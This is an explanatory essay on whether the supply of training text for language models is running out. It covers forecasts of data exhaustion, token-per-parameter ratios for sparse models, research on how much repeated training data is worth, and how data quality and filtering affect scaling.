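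Some website owners are restricting access by crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. They can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined the sites behind C4, a cleaned sample of Common Crawl. Within a year, new robots.txt restrictions covered about 5 percent of all C4 tokens, but 28 percent of those from the most important and actively maintained sites. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45 percent of C4's tokens. Crawlers can ignore these rules, which also do not erase copies that developers already have. The rules mainly reduce access to new text of good quality, and Epoch AI's count of pages does not capture this loss.

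Developers also buy text. DeepSeek lists both public web pages and licensed data as sources for V4. In July 2026, TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* ("AI companies buy up used books in bulk") reported single orders of 1,000 to 1 million books, and booksellers whose sales had risen fivefold within months. If a book has 100,000 words, a million books contain about 125 billion tokens. That is less than half a percent of a modern training set, so such purchases can improve the quality of the data but add little to the amount.

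Paying people to write would not solve the problem either. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

### The forecast in late 2026

Epoch AI counts the text as used up when a single training run processes as many tokens as the adjusted stock contains. To forecast this date, Villalobos and colleagues gave equal weight to two projections. One extends the past growth of training sets. The other applies the 20-token rule to the compute that developers are projected to be able to afford. The median date is 2028, for a run of about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, and the 80 percent interval is 2026 to 2032.

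Overtraining uses up the text sooner. If the largest models train on five times as many tokens per parameter as the rule recommends, the text runs out in 2027, and at 100 times, it would have run out in 2025.

The range is still in use. Data Stewards' *AI summer data winter* notes that the AI Index Report 2026, an annual survey of the field, cites projections of exhaustion between 2026 and 2032. The training sets that developers have disclosed are well short of it:

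- **Kimi K3 (July 2026).** The launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), gives the model's size, 2.8 trillion parameters, but no token count.
- **DeepSeek-V4 (2026).** DeepSeek trained the larger version, V4-Pro, on 33 trillion tokens and the smaller one, V4-Flash, on 32 trillion. The collection contained just over 32 trillion, so each run amounted to about one pass.
- **Kimi K2.5 (January 2026).** Moonshot AI trained an earlier model, Kimi K2, on a further 15 trillion tokens of text and other media, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Kimi K2 itself had used 15.5 trillion, as *Kimi K2* (2025) reports.
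- **Llama 4 Scout and Qwen 3 (2025).** Meta used 40 trillion tokens for Llama 4 Scout, and Alibaba used 36 trillion for Qwen 3.
- **Llama 3 (2024).** Meta used 15 trillion tokens.

Villalobos and colleagues put the largest training sets of 2024 at around 10 trillion tokens. At 2.4-fold growth per year, they would have reached about 58 trillion two years later, compared with DeepSeek's 33 trillion. Disclosed sizes more than doubled after Llama 3 and then stopped growing, with the largest set in the list dating from 2025. A shortage of good text could explain why growth stopped, but so could stricter filtering or a decision to use compute for later stages of training.

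The largest closed models may have used far more. OpenAI did not disclose a figure for GPT-4, nor Google for Gemini Ultra, and Epoch AI inferred about 13 trillion tokens from their estimated compute. The disclosed figures therefore do not rule out text running out in 2026, though they show no sign of it. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are about a third of Epoch AI's central estimate of distinct usable text, and a ninth of its estimate that includes repetition.

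### How many tokens a larger run needs

If a model trains on r tokens per parameter, then D = rN. Substituting this into C = 6ND gives the number of tokens that a compute budget calls for:

D = √(rC/6)

A run of 10²⁷ operations at 20 tokens per parameter would train a model with 2.9 trillion parameters on about 58 trillion tokens. That is more text than any model in the list used, but less than Epoch AI's estimate of the stock of distinct, usable text.

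Nesov argued that 20 is far too low for the models that developers now build. Most recent ones are mixture-of-experts models, also called sparse models. Parts of these networks are made up of many small subnetworks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but only 49 billion are active for any one token. Compute depends on the active parameters, so N in the formula includes only those.

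Nesov calculated a higher ratio by combining two results. Meta found that 40 tokens per parameter was best for its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train. That model is dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) found that sparse models do best with more tokens per active parameter than dense ones, about 3 times as many when one in eight parameters is active and about 6 times as many when one in 32 is. Multiplying 40 by 6 gives 240 tokens per active parameter.

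| Training compute | 20 tokens per parameter | 40 | 120 | 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 58 trillion | 82 trillion | 141 trillion | 200 trillion |
| 4 × 10²⁷ | 115 trillion | 163 trillion | 283 trillion | 400 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 408 trillion | 577 trillion | 1,000 trillion | 1,414 trillion |

Nesov expected the largest data centre of 2026 to handle a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations, and a $140 billion system to reach 5 × 10²⁸ in 2028 or 2029. At 240 tokens per parameter, the first run would need 400 trillion tokens and the second about 1,400 trillion. Five passes over the 40 trillion tokens used to train Llama 4 Scout would provide half of the 400 trillion. Reaching 1,400 trillion would take 14 passes over 100 trillion tokens, which Nesov thought would probably not work well.

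Epoch AI also expects a run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations in 2028, but estimates that it will need only about 400 trillion tokens. This estimate is lower entirely because it assumes 20 tokens per parameter instead of 240.

### Is 240 tokens per parameter right?

Recent sparse models train on even more tokens per active parameter:

| Model | Tokens | Active parameters | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter |
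|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 49 billion | 673 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32 trillion | 13 billion | 2,462 | 113 |
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | 32 billion | 484 | 16 |

This does not confirm the figure, because 240 is meant to be the compute-optimal ratio, which developers exceed when they overtrain. DeepSeek used about 10²⁵ operations to train V4-Pro. At Nesov's ratio, that much compute would train a model with 82 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained a smaller model on more text, as one would expect from deliberate overtraining.

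Both of Nesov's steps are open to doubt. The ratio of 40 tokens per parameter is one company's measurement on its own data. Nesov suggested that the best ratio may keep rising as larger datasets include worse text, but Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the Chinchilla formula implies that it falls slightly as compute grows. Starting from 20 instead of 40 would give 120 tokens per active parameter, and the run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations would need 283 trillion tokens.

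The multiplier of 6 depends on how sparse models become. According to *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), sparser models always look better if a developer counts only arithmetic operations. Real chips limit how sparse a model can usefully be, because very sparse models need a lot of memory and leave more computing power idle. In one example, a five-day run on four servers became infeasible once more than 96 percent of the parameters were inactive, and the best design was less sparse than that.

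The best ratio also depends on the task. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that accuracy on reasoning tasks peaked near 20 tokens per total parameter, while accuracy on tasks that depend on memorised facts was higher with more parameters and fewer tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2 were both trained at close to 20 tokens per total parameter. A model as sparse as V4-Pro would need about 650 tokens per active parameter to keep that ratio, so a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations would need about 660 trillion tokens.

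So 240 tokens per parameter is a reasonable guess within a wide range. The conclusion depends only weakly on this ratio, since the number of tokens needed grows with its square root. Even at 20 tokens per parameter, a compute-optimal run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations would need 115 trillion tokens, slightly more than Epoch AI's central estimate of the distinct usable text on the public web.

### Five orders of magnitude and one internet

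The sceptic in Patel's *Will scaling work?* extends the scaling curves and estimates that a model able to write a scientific paper would take 10³⁵ operations to train. The sceptic concludes that this would require 100,000 times as much data as seems to exist.

The arithmetic depends on an old estimate of the stock of text. At 20 tokens per parameter, training with 10³⁵ operations requires about 580,000 trillion tokens. That is 58,000 times the 10 trillion tokens of good text in Epoch AI's 2022 estimate, a gap of nearly five orders of magnitude. It is about 1,900 times the 300 trillion tokens in the 2024 estimate, a gap of a little over three orders.

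The sceptic's threshold of 10³⁵ operations now also looks too high. Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K3 took about two hours to reproduce a set of published results in computational astrophysics, work that would take an experienced researcher one or two weeks. The model reviewed more than 20 papers, wrote over 3,000 lines of code and found inconsistencies in published formulas. Even the largest run that Nesov thought possible in 2026 would use 25 million times less compute than that threshold.

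Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a stronger version of the argument at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. He said that compute keeps growing through better chips and larger data centres but data does not, because "we have but one internet". He compared data to a fossil fuel and predicted that pretraining as we know it would end and other methods would take over.

This argument assumes that demand keeps growing 2.4-fold a year, though the disclosed training sets of 2025 and 2026 suggest that growth has slowed. It hardly depends on the size of the stock. At 2.4-fold annual growth, a stock of 1,000 trillion tokens, the top of Epoch AI's interval, lasts only 2.6 years longer than one of 100 trillion, the bottom. The argument also needs no estimate of how much compute intelligence requires.

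For text, Epoch AI's estimates do not support Elon Musk's claim, reported in TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*, that AI training had already "exhausted basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge". Most private writing remains unused, and the disclosed training sets are smaller than the usable part of the public web.

### What happens after the text runs out

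After running out of new text, a developer could still train larger models on the same dataset, which Villalobos and colleagues call undertraining. They estimated that with 300 trillion tokens, this could match the improvement from up to two more orders of magnitude of balanced growth, after which loss would level off.

The Chinchilla formula shows how the slowdown would develop. Suppose a model with 15 trillion parameters trains on 300 trillion tokens, using 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations. The table gives the predicted distance from the loss floor as compute grows further. The predictions use the refit constants and generously count all 300 trillion tokens as new.

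| Further compute | Only the model grows | Model and data both grow |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| 10 times | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| 100 times | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 times | 0.012 | 0.007 |

The lack of new text makes almost no difference for the first tenfold increase. After a thousandfold increase, the model is close to its limit of 0.011, while a model with unlimited text would still be improving. With the published Chinchilla constants, however, enlarging only the model gives about half the benefit of balanced growth from the first tenfold increase onwards, and the total gain available is worth closer to one order of magnitude than two.

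Undertraining also leaves the developer with a very large model that is expensive to run, the opposite of what DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have chosen.

Better methods could postpone the plateau. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that improved techniques cut the compute needed for a given performance by about 60 percent a year, partly by getting more out of the same data. They expected developers to spend much more on data efficiency, other kinds of data and machine-generated text once data became scarcer than compute, and thought these efforts would probably succeed. In 2023, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated a 10 percent chance that a lack of data would halt scaling.

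Developers may also have more time than the table suggests. Nesov expects spending on training systems to stop rising around 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. If spending levels off, compute would grow only as fast as chips become cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year, and a tenfold increase would take nearly seven years. A commenter who expected chip production to keep expanding estimated growth of about 1.56-fold a year, which would shorten that to about five years.

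## What a repeated token is worth

A developer who has run out of new text can train on the old text again. Experiments since 2023 show that a second pass is worth nearly as much as new text, that each further pass is worth less, and that too many passes make the model worse.

A model trained on the same passages many times begins to overfit. It memorises details that do not help it predict other text, such as the exact wording of one web page. Its loss on the training text keeps falling while its loss on unseen text rises. How soon this happens depends on the size of the model, the amount of unique text and the training recipe.

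### Converting repeats into new text

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) proposed the formula that later work on repetition starts from. It replaces D in the Chinchilla formula with the effective data, D′, the amount of new text that would lower the loss as much as the repeated text does.

Suppose each pass over U unique tokens is worth a fixed fraction, 1 − δ, of the pass before it. The effective data is then U multiplied by 1 + (1 − δ) + (1 − δ)² and so on. When δ is small, this is close to:

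D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

R is the number of passes after the first, and R* equals (1 − δ)/δ, where δ is the fraction of value lost with each pass. Fitting the formula to 182 training runs gave R* = 15.4, so each pass is worth about 94 percent of the one before.

| Passes over the same text | Worth in passes of new text | Worth of the last pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.73 | 0.85 |
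| 8 | 6.62 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 10.58 | 0.39 |
| 40 | 15.17 | 0.08 |
| Unlimited | 16.39 | 0 |

The largest runs support the upper rows. One model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained for four passes on 44 billion tokens, and its loss was only 0.5 percent higher than that of an identical model trained once on 178 billion tokens. In smaller models, neither making four passes nor replacing up to half of the text with Python code noticeably lowered the average score on 19 language tasks. Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that a developer could get eight times as many useful tokens by doubling a dataset with code and then training on it for four passes.

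The formula also supports the multiplier of 2 to 5 that Villalobos and colleagues used to allow for repetition. Three passes over a dataset are worth one pass over 2.9 times as much new text, and five are worth one pass over 4.5 times as much.

R* is much less certain than it looks in the table. Muennighoff and colleagues also assumed that parameters lose value when a model is too large for its data. Without that assumption, the best fit for R* was 2.9, which makes four passes over the same data worth only 2.9 passes over new data. When Lovelace and colleagues fitted the data part of the formula to their own runs, they got an R* of 7.8, which makes unlimited passes worth 8.8 passes over new data.

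### Loss that rises with repetition

In this formula D′ always grows with R, so more repetition can never raise the loss, but it did in the team's experiments. With 100 million unique tokens, loss was lowest after about 59 passes, in a model about 20 times larger than the Chinchilla formula recommends for that much text, and further passes or parameters raised it. In the journal version of the paper (2025), the team also describes several models whose loss rose at 200 passes and then fell again, a pattern called double descent.

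Muennighoff and colleagues left most of these runs out of the fit. They argued that a developer can always stop training early or choose a smaller model, so there is little need to predict how high the loss climbs. They also tried a formula whose exponents shrink with repetition, which allows loss to rise, but it overestimated the value of repeated text.

Lovelace and colleagues instead modelled the harm directly. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, with up to 16 passes. Their formula counts every repeated token as new and then adds a penalty for overfitting:

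L = E + A/N^α + B/(U·(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U

The penalty grows with the number of extra passes, R. It also grows with parameters per unique token, N/U, because a larger model has more capacity to memorise a small dataset. P is a fitted constant. The formula explains 95 percent of the variation in loss among the runs with repetition, compared with 58 percent for the effective-data formula. With a longer version of the penalty, P·R^δ·(N/U^γ)^κ, it explains 99 percent. The new exponent δ is about 1.7, so doubling the number of extra passes roughly triples the penalty.

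The table applies the longer version to a model with about 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens.

| Passes | Data term | Overfitting penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.01 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.90 |

The penalty for repetition is tiny at first, and eight passes over the same text still lower the loss more than 80 percent as much as an equal amount of new text would. Between eight and 16 passes, the penalty grows faster than the data term shrinks, so the extra training raises the loss.

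Lovelace and colleagues then tested the advice that each formula gives. For a fixed amount of unique text and compute, they calculated the model size and number of passes that each formula recommends, trained that model and measured its loss. (They report perplexity, and the loss is its natural logarithm.)

| Unique tokens | Compute | Chinchilla formula | Effective-data formula | Penalty formula |
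|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 280M parameters, 12 passes: 3.23 | 500M, 7 passes: 3.17 | 700M, 5 passes: 3.13 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 390M, 8 passes: 2.94 | 550M, 6 passes: 2.93 | 700M, 5 passes: 2.92 |
| 500 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 700M, 10 passes: 3.02 | 950M, 7 passes: 2.96 | 2.2B, 3 passes: 2.88 |

The last two rows use the same amount of text. A developer who followed the Chinchilla formula would have doubled the compute and got a worse model, with a loss of 3.02 instead of 2.94. The effective-data formula leads to the same mistake. Only the penalty formula, which called for a much larger model and fewer passes, led to a lower loss with the extra compute.

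Muennighoff and colleagues had advised the opposite, a smaller model and more passes. In their test of this advice with 25 billion unique tokens, a model of 6.3 billion parameters reached a slightly lower loss than one of 8.7 billion that used the same compute. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants in the formula. Muennighoff's team had taken A, B, E and the exponents from runs by Hoffmann's team, and these constants explained only 71 percent of the variation among the single-pass runs by Muennighoff's team. Constants fitted to the Muennighoff team's own runs explained 99 percent, and with them the team's formula also favours larger models and fewer passes.

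### Two ways to price a repeat

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, point out that a repeated token's value depends on what it is compared with. A developer with no more text needs to know whether another pass is better than stopping, while one who could still find new text needs to know how much worse a repeated token is than a new one. Chai and Xiong measured both by training models with 23 to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 passes and comparing each with models of the same size trained only on new text.

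To measure the value of repeating, they found the amount of new text, U′, that gives the same loss in a single pass. If D is the total number of tokens processed, the average value of a repeated token is:

v = (U′ − U)/(D − U)

For example, if two passes over 1 billion tokens give the same loss as one pass over 1.9 billion, v is 0.9. A repeated token is as good as a new one when v is 1 and worthless when v is 0.

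On the second pass, a repeated token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens at every training length tested. The value of later passes depended on the number of tokens processed per parameter. Over eight passes, repeated tokens were worth nothing on average, or did harm, when the model processed five tokens per parameter. At 300 tokens per parameter, each was worth an average of 0.65 fresh tokens.

Chai and Xiong define the critical epoch count as the number of passes at which the average repeated token is worth half a new one:

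critical epoch count ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

This gives about 5.5 passes at 20 tokens per parameter and 10.6 at 300, close to the measured values. The result hardly depends on model size. By the same definition, the effective-data formula with R* = 15.4 gives about 25 passes. The gap is probably so large partly because Muennighoff and colleagues excluded runs that overfitted, and partly because Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, a common safeguard against overfitting.

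They also calculated how best to use compute on a fixed amount of text. At first, model size and the number of passes should grow together as compute increases. With 500 million unique tokens, the predicted loss reaches its minimum at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes. Beyond that point, more compute raises the loss however the developer divides it between model size and passes, at least within the range they tested. With 1 billion unique tokens, the minimum is at 297 million parameters and 5.6 passes. Much larger models, trained on fewer than five tokens per parameter, might reach an even lower loss, as in Lovelace's experiments.

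The minimum is therefore specific to one recipe and one range of models. Within that range, it is a stronger limit than a plateau, because a developer who keeps enlarging the run without new text or a new recipe ends up with a worse model.

### Why earlier results seemed to conflict

Before this work, published advice on repeating training data was contradictory. Muennighoff and colleagues had found that four passes over the data did almost no harm. But Xue and colleagues (2023) had found that repetition harms larger models more, and Hernandez and colleagues (2022) had found that repeating even a small part of the data can damage a model.

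Chai and Xiong explain these results with the ratio in Lovelace's penalty, R·N/U, which is the number of extra passes divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. Compared with training on the same amount of new text, repetition raised the loss by about 0.02 × (R·N/U)^1.07 bits per byte. At four bytes per token, 0.01 bits per byte is about 0.03 nats per token. Whether repetition raises the loss more in larger models therefore depends on how the ratio changes with model size, which depends on what the experimenter keeps fixed.

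| What stays fixed as models grow | Change in R·N/U | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion unique tokens | Rises | Best number of passes falls from 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion |
| 2.5 unique tokens per parameter | Almost none | Best number stays near 4 on web text |
| 20 processed tokens per parameter, half of them from a subset repeated eight times | Falls slightly | Cost of repetition falls by a fifth to a third between 45 million and 1.2 billion parameters |

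Muennighoff and colleagues trained on about 20 tokens per parameter over four passes, or about five unique tokens per parameter. Four passes means three repeats, so the ratio is 3/5, or 0.6, and the predicted increase in loss is only about 0.01 bits per byte. Xue and colleagues trained larger models on the same text, which raised the ratio. Hernandez and colleagues repeated a small subset many times, which makes the ratio very large for that subset.

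The ratio does not capture when the repeats occur or whether the whole dataset is repeated, and both affect the loss. Repeating each portion of the data several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the same repeats over the whole run. Repeating only part of a dataset raised the loss about a quarter as much as the formula for whole datasets implies.

The kind of text also matters, though the evidence is mixed. Chai and Xiong trained separate models on seven sources and found that the more predictable ones, above all computer code, suffered most from heavy repetition. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, found the reverse when they repeated code, mathematics, encyclopaedia articles or medical text within a larger mixture of web pages. The text with the lowest loss benefited from the most repeats,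 and mathematics did best at about five. Each repeat also replaced some web text and gave the subject a larger share of training, so the best number of repeats partly reflects how much the model gains from that larger share. This experiment is closer to normal practice, because developers usually repeat selected sources within a mixture.

### Weight decay and ensembles

The limits described so far apply to fairly standard training recipes, and a different recipe can change them substantially. The simplest change is stronger weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter stays large only if the training data keep pushing it away from zero. A pattern that occurs in many documents does this far more consistently than a detail that appears on only one page, so weight decay makes memorisation harder.

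Lovelace and colleagues raised weight decay from its usual strength of 0.1 to 1.0, and the fitted penalty constant P fell from 0.023 to 0.007. The stronger setting gives a higher loss when all the text is new, but with 250 million unique tokens it began to give a lower loss than the usual setting at about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. At 10¹⁹ operations, the best model with strong weight decay reached a loss of 3.01, compared with 3.14 for the best one with the usual setting.

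Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss could go if text were scarce and compute were unlimited. They started with 200 million tokens of web text. Under the standard recipe, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after the team tuned the number of passes over the data for each.

They then tuned weight decay as well. The best setting for their largest models was 3.2, more than 30 times the usual strength. Loss now fell steadily with model size, close to 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of parameters in billions. The 3.43 estimates the loss an infinitely large model would reach when trained on those 200 million tokens.

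Kim and colleagues trained several models on the same text, each with a different random starting point and order of documents, and averaged their predictions. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each had a lower loss than the estimate for one infinitely large model. To explain this, they cite a theory that many features of the data can each support a correct prediction, that a single model tends to rely on only some of them, and that separately trained models rely on different ones.

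| Recipe | Estimated best loss from 200 million tokens | Data efficiency, with extrapolation | Data efficiency, models actually trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with tuned repetition | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 | 2.09 |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17 | 3.75 |

Data efficiency is how many times more unique text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss. The standard recipe already repeats data, so these gains are in addition to those from repetition. The last column is more reliable because the larger figures assume infinitely many, infinitely large models. Even without that assumption, five models of 1.4 billion parameters made each unique token worth 3.75 under the standard recipe.

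The resulting model need not require much compute to run. Kim and colleagues used an ensemble of eight models to train a single model of 300 million parameters, an eighth of the ensemble's total size, which kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement.

The team repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens. Fitted curves for the three recipes had similar exponents and floors, which implies that as the dataset grows, the advantage stays at about the same multiple. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, using text 5.17 times as efficiently would allow about 27 times as much compute. This would be a one-off gain of the kind that Patel's sceptic described.

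Kim and colleagues further trained an existing model of 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 percent on three sets of mathematics problems, while a single model trained on 73 billion tokens from the same collection averaged 39.2 percent. The comparison favors the ensemble because the team had also improved other settings that the larger run did not use. Smaller batches alone had raised the score from 30.6 to 34.5 percent.

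### Diffusion models and hidden words

Some researchers have looked for other kinds of models that learn more from scarce text. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens, using the text on both sides. Each pass over a document hides different tokens, so the model trains on a new set of predictions each time.

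In 2025, two teams, led by Prabhudesai and by Ni, reported that diffusion models beat autoregressive ones when both trained repeatedly on limited text. Xu and colleagues reproduced the result and then changed the weight decay. With 100 million unique tokens and 257 million parameters, the losses were:

| Weight decay | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Usual (0.1) | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

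Most of the supposed advantage of diffusion models came from comparing them with autoregressive models that lacked protection against overfitting. The measured loss of a diffusion model is only an upper limit on its true loss, so the second row does not show that diffusion models are worse.

Hiding tokens still helped a little. Xu and colleagues trained autoregressive models to predict each passage from left to right, once with the passage intact and once with random tokens hidden. When added to strong weight decay, the hiding lowered the loss by 0.006 in the smallest model and by about 0.03 in the two largest, which had 664 million and 1.4 billion parameters. With 200 to 400 million unique tokens, the team estimated that the gain was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text.

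The evidence from tests of ability is weaker. The largest model's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, rose from 45 to 55 percent, but guessing would score 50. The other changes were small.

Chai and Xiong tried a similar idea, splitting the same text into different tokens on each pass. This raised the loss slightly with up to four passes but lowered it by 0.15 bits per byte with 16. Varying the text seems to help mainly when a model would otherwise overfit badly.

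### From millions of tokens to trillions

Most of these experiments used between 100 million and a few billion unique tokens, while Epoch AI's central estimate is that the public web holds about 100 trillion tokens of distinct, usable text. Applying the results to that stock means extrapolating by a factor of at least 10,000. That is a larger extrapolation than in most of the scaling forecasts that critics dispute on the grounds that data is finite.

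Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 20 trillion parameters on four passes over 100 trillion tokens. That takes 4.8 × 10²⁸ operations, about the size of run that Epoch AI expects in 2028. The ratio R·N/U is 0.6, the same as in Muennighoff's run with 8.7 billion parameters and 44 billion unique tokens. If the penalty for repetition depended only on this ratio, it would be the same in both runs. The table compares the penalty with the benefit of the three extra passes, measured by how much the Chinchilla data term would fall if repeated tokens counted as new.

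| | 8.7 billion parameters, 44 billion unique tokens | 20 trillion parameters, 100 trillion unique tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit if repeats were as good as new text | 0.14 | 0.016 |
| Measured cost | about 0.01 | none available |
| Cost, Lovelace's simple penalty, usual weight decay | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Cost, longer penalty, usual weight decay | 0.04 | 1.7 |
| Cost, longer penalty, strong weight decay | 0.0006 | 0.0004 |

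In the smaller run, the penalty for repeating text was less than a tenth of the benefit of adding new text. If the penalty stayed the same size at 100 trillion tokens, it would cancel most of the benefit, because new text adds so little at that scale. With the refit Chinchilla constants, the benefit is only 0.006, and the penalty would exceed it. So the finding that four passes are nearly as good as new text holds at that scale only if the penalty shrinks about as fast as the benefit.

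The evidence is mixed on whether model size changes how much repetition a model can tolerate. Chai and Xiong found that the critical epoch count hardly changed with model size. Li and colleagues found that the best number of repeats rose slightly with size when tokens per parameter stayed fixed, and concluded that if a small model can safely repeat its data a given number of times, a larger one can too. But in Chai and Xiong's experiment with a repeated subset, the harm from repetition fell by only a fifth to a third as models grew from 45 million to 1.2 billion parameters, while the Chinchilla data term would fall by about 60 percent over that range.

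The fitted formulas cannot settle the question. The longer penalty formula fits Lovelace's runs almost perfectly, but it predicts a penalty of anywhere from 0.0004 to 1.7 for the large run, depending on the weight decay. The upper figure is probably far too high, since the same fit already overestimates the penalty in Muennighoff's run about fourfold, although the two teams used different text. Predictions of the loss itself also differ. Xu and colleagues' formula implies that an infinitely large model trained on 100 trillion unique tokens would reach a loss of about 0.84, while Kim and colleagues' curves, fitted to web text from the same collection, have floors of about 1.9.

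For sparse models, it is also uncertain whether N should include all parameters or only the active ones. Nesov's ratio implies 14 passes over 100 trillion tokens, which makes R·N/U about 0.8 if N includes only the active parameters, but about 24 if it includes all of them and one in 32 is active. Li and colleagues cite a finding that sparse models benefit from more passes than dense ones, which suggests that using all parameters overstates the risk.

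The improved recipes also need a great deal of compute. Kim and colleagues' ensemble of five models used about 10,000 times as much as a single compute-optimal pass over its 200 million tokens. One such pass over 100 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10²⁷ operations, so the same multiple would be about 3 × 10³¹, or 600 times the compute of the run expected in 2028. In Lovelace's experiments, strong weight decay helped only above roughly 130 to 170 times the compute of a single pass, though milder settings help with less. The 2028 run would have about 17 times the compute of a single pass.

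Chai and Xiong's models, trained without weight decay, stopped improving at about 35 times the compute of a single pass over the data, with both 500 million and 1 billion unique tokens. If that multiple held for 100 trillion tokens, extra compute would stop helping at about 10²⁹ operations, twice the compute of the training run expected in 2028.

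## How data quality changes the curve

A developer who runs short of good text can train on worse text instead of repeating the good text. The web has plenty of worse text, such as product listings, spam and broken menus. A scaling law that only counts tokens treats good and bad text alike. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) illustrates the problem with an extreme case, a training set of a trillion tokens that are all the word "the". How useful a poor page is depends on the size of the model and the compute used to train it, so the amount of usable text depends on them too.

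### How developers measure quality

Data quality is how much a given amount of text lowers a model's loss or improves its performance on chosen tests. The same page can be good data for one test and poor data for another. A forum thread about a football match does little for a model's mathematics but may help it follow everyday conversation. Measuring quality directly for billions of pages would take billions of training runs, so developers estimate it with rules, classifiers and small test runs.

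Filtering training data with simple rules takes the least compute. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) lists filters that discard documents that are in the wrong language, have odd punctuation or too many symbols, or score badly on a measure such as readability. Such rules remove obvious junk but cannot separate good explanations from dull ones.

Developers can use a classifier to try to select good training data. They collect a small set of good documents, such as Wikipedia pages, and train the classifier to distinguish them from ordinary web pages. The classifier then scores every page, and the developers keep the top few percent. The score measures how closely a page resembles the chosen examples, not how useful it is. The survey cites a finding that these filters can discard good writing in dialect or colloquial language. According to *Removing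 Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), they also favour whatever in the good set looks least like the ordinary web, so the pages they keep are not simply more text like the good set.

The choice of examples therefore matters a great deal. *MiniCPM4* (2025), which describes language models for phones and other small devices, assumes that text which improves a model in training is also the best text for teaching a classifier. Its developers used fastText, a simple and fast classifier, because having a large language model judge every page takes far more computing power. The number of copies of a document can also indicate its quality. Developers usually remove duplicates, but *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) found that, in one filtered web collection, documents with many copies were likely to be better than average.

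Test runs come closest to the definition of data quality. A developer trains small models on several candidate datasets and picks the one that gives the best results. *DataDecide* (2025) tested how well this works, using 25 datasets and 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Small models predicted the best dataset with little compute for MMLU and for a set of school science questions. For questions about social situations, the best dataset was hard to predict at every size. Even the largest of these models was small by commercial standards, and the best dataset can change as models grow.

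### Does better data lower the curve or steepen it?

In the Chinchilla formula, better data could reduce the coefficient B or increase the exponent β. Reducing B has the same effect as multiplying the amount of data by a fixed factor at every scale. With a larger β, that factor increases as the dataset grows, so it would do much more to relieve a shortage.

*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) suggested that error might fall faster with dataset size if developers pruned their data, which means ranking the training examples and discarding the least useful. The paper analysed a perceptron, a very simple network that separates two classes of examples with a flat boundary. With n random examples, the perceptron's error falls in proportion to 1/n, because each new example adds less information about where the boundary lies. If a developer keeps only the examples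 closest to the boundary, each one continues to add information, and the error can fall exponentially with the number kept.

To get this result, the developer must prune a larger share of the examples as the collection grows. Keeping a fixed share helps at first, but the error then returns to a power law with the original exponent. The ranking must also be accurate. If the model that ranks the examples places its boundary 10 degrees away from the true one, keeping less than 24 percent of a large collection brings no further improvement. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46 percent.

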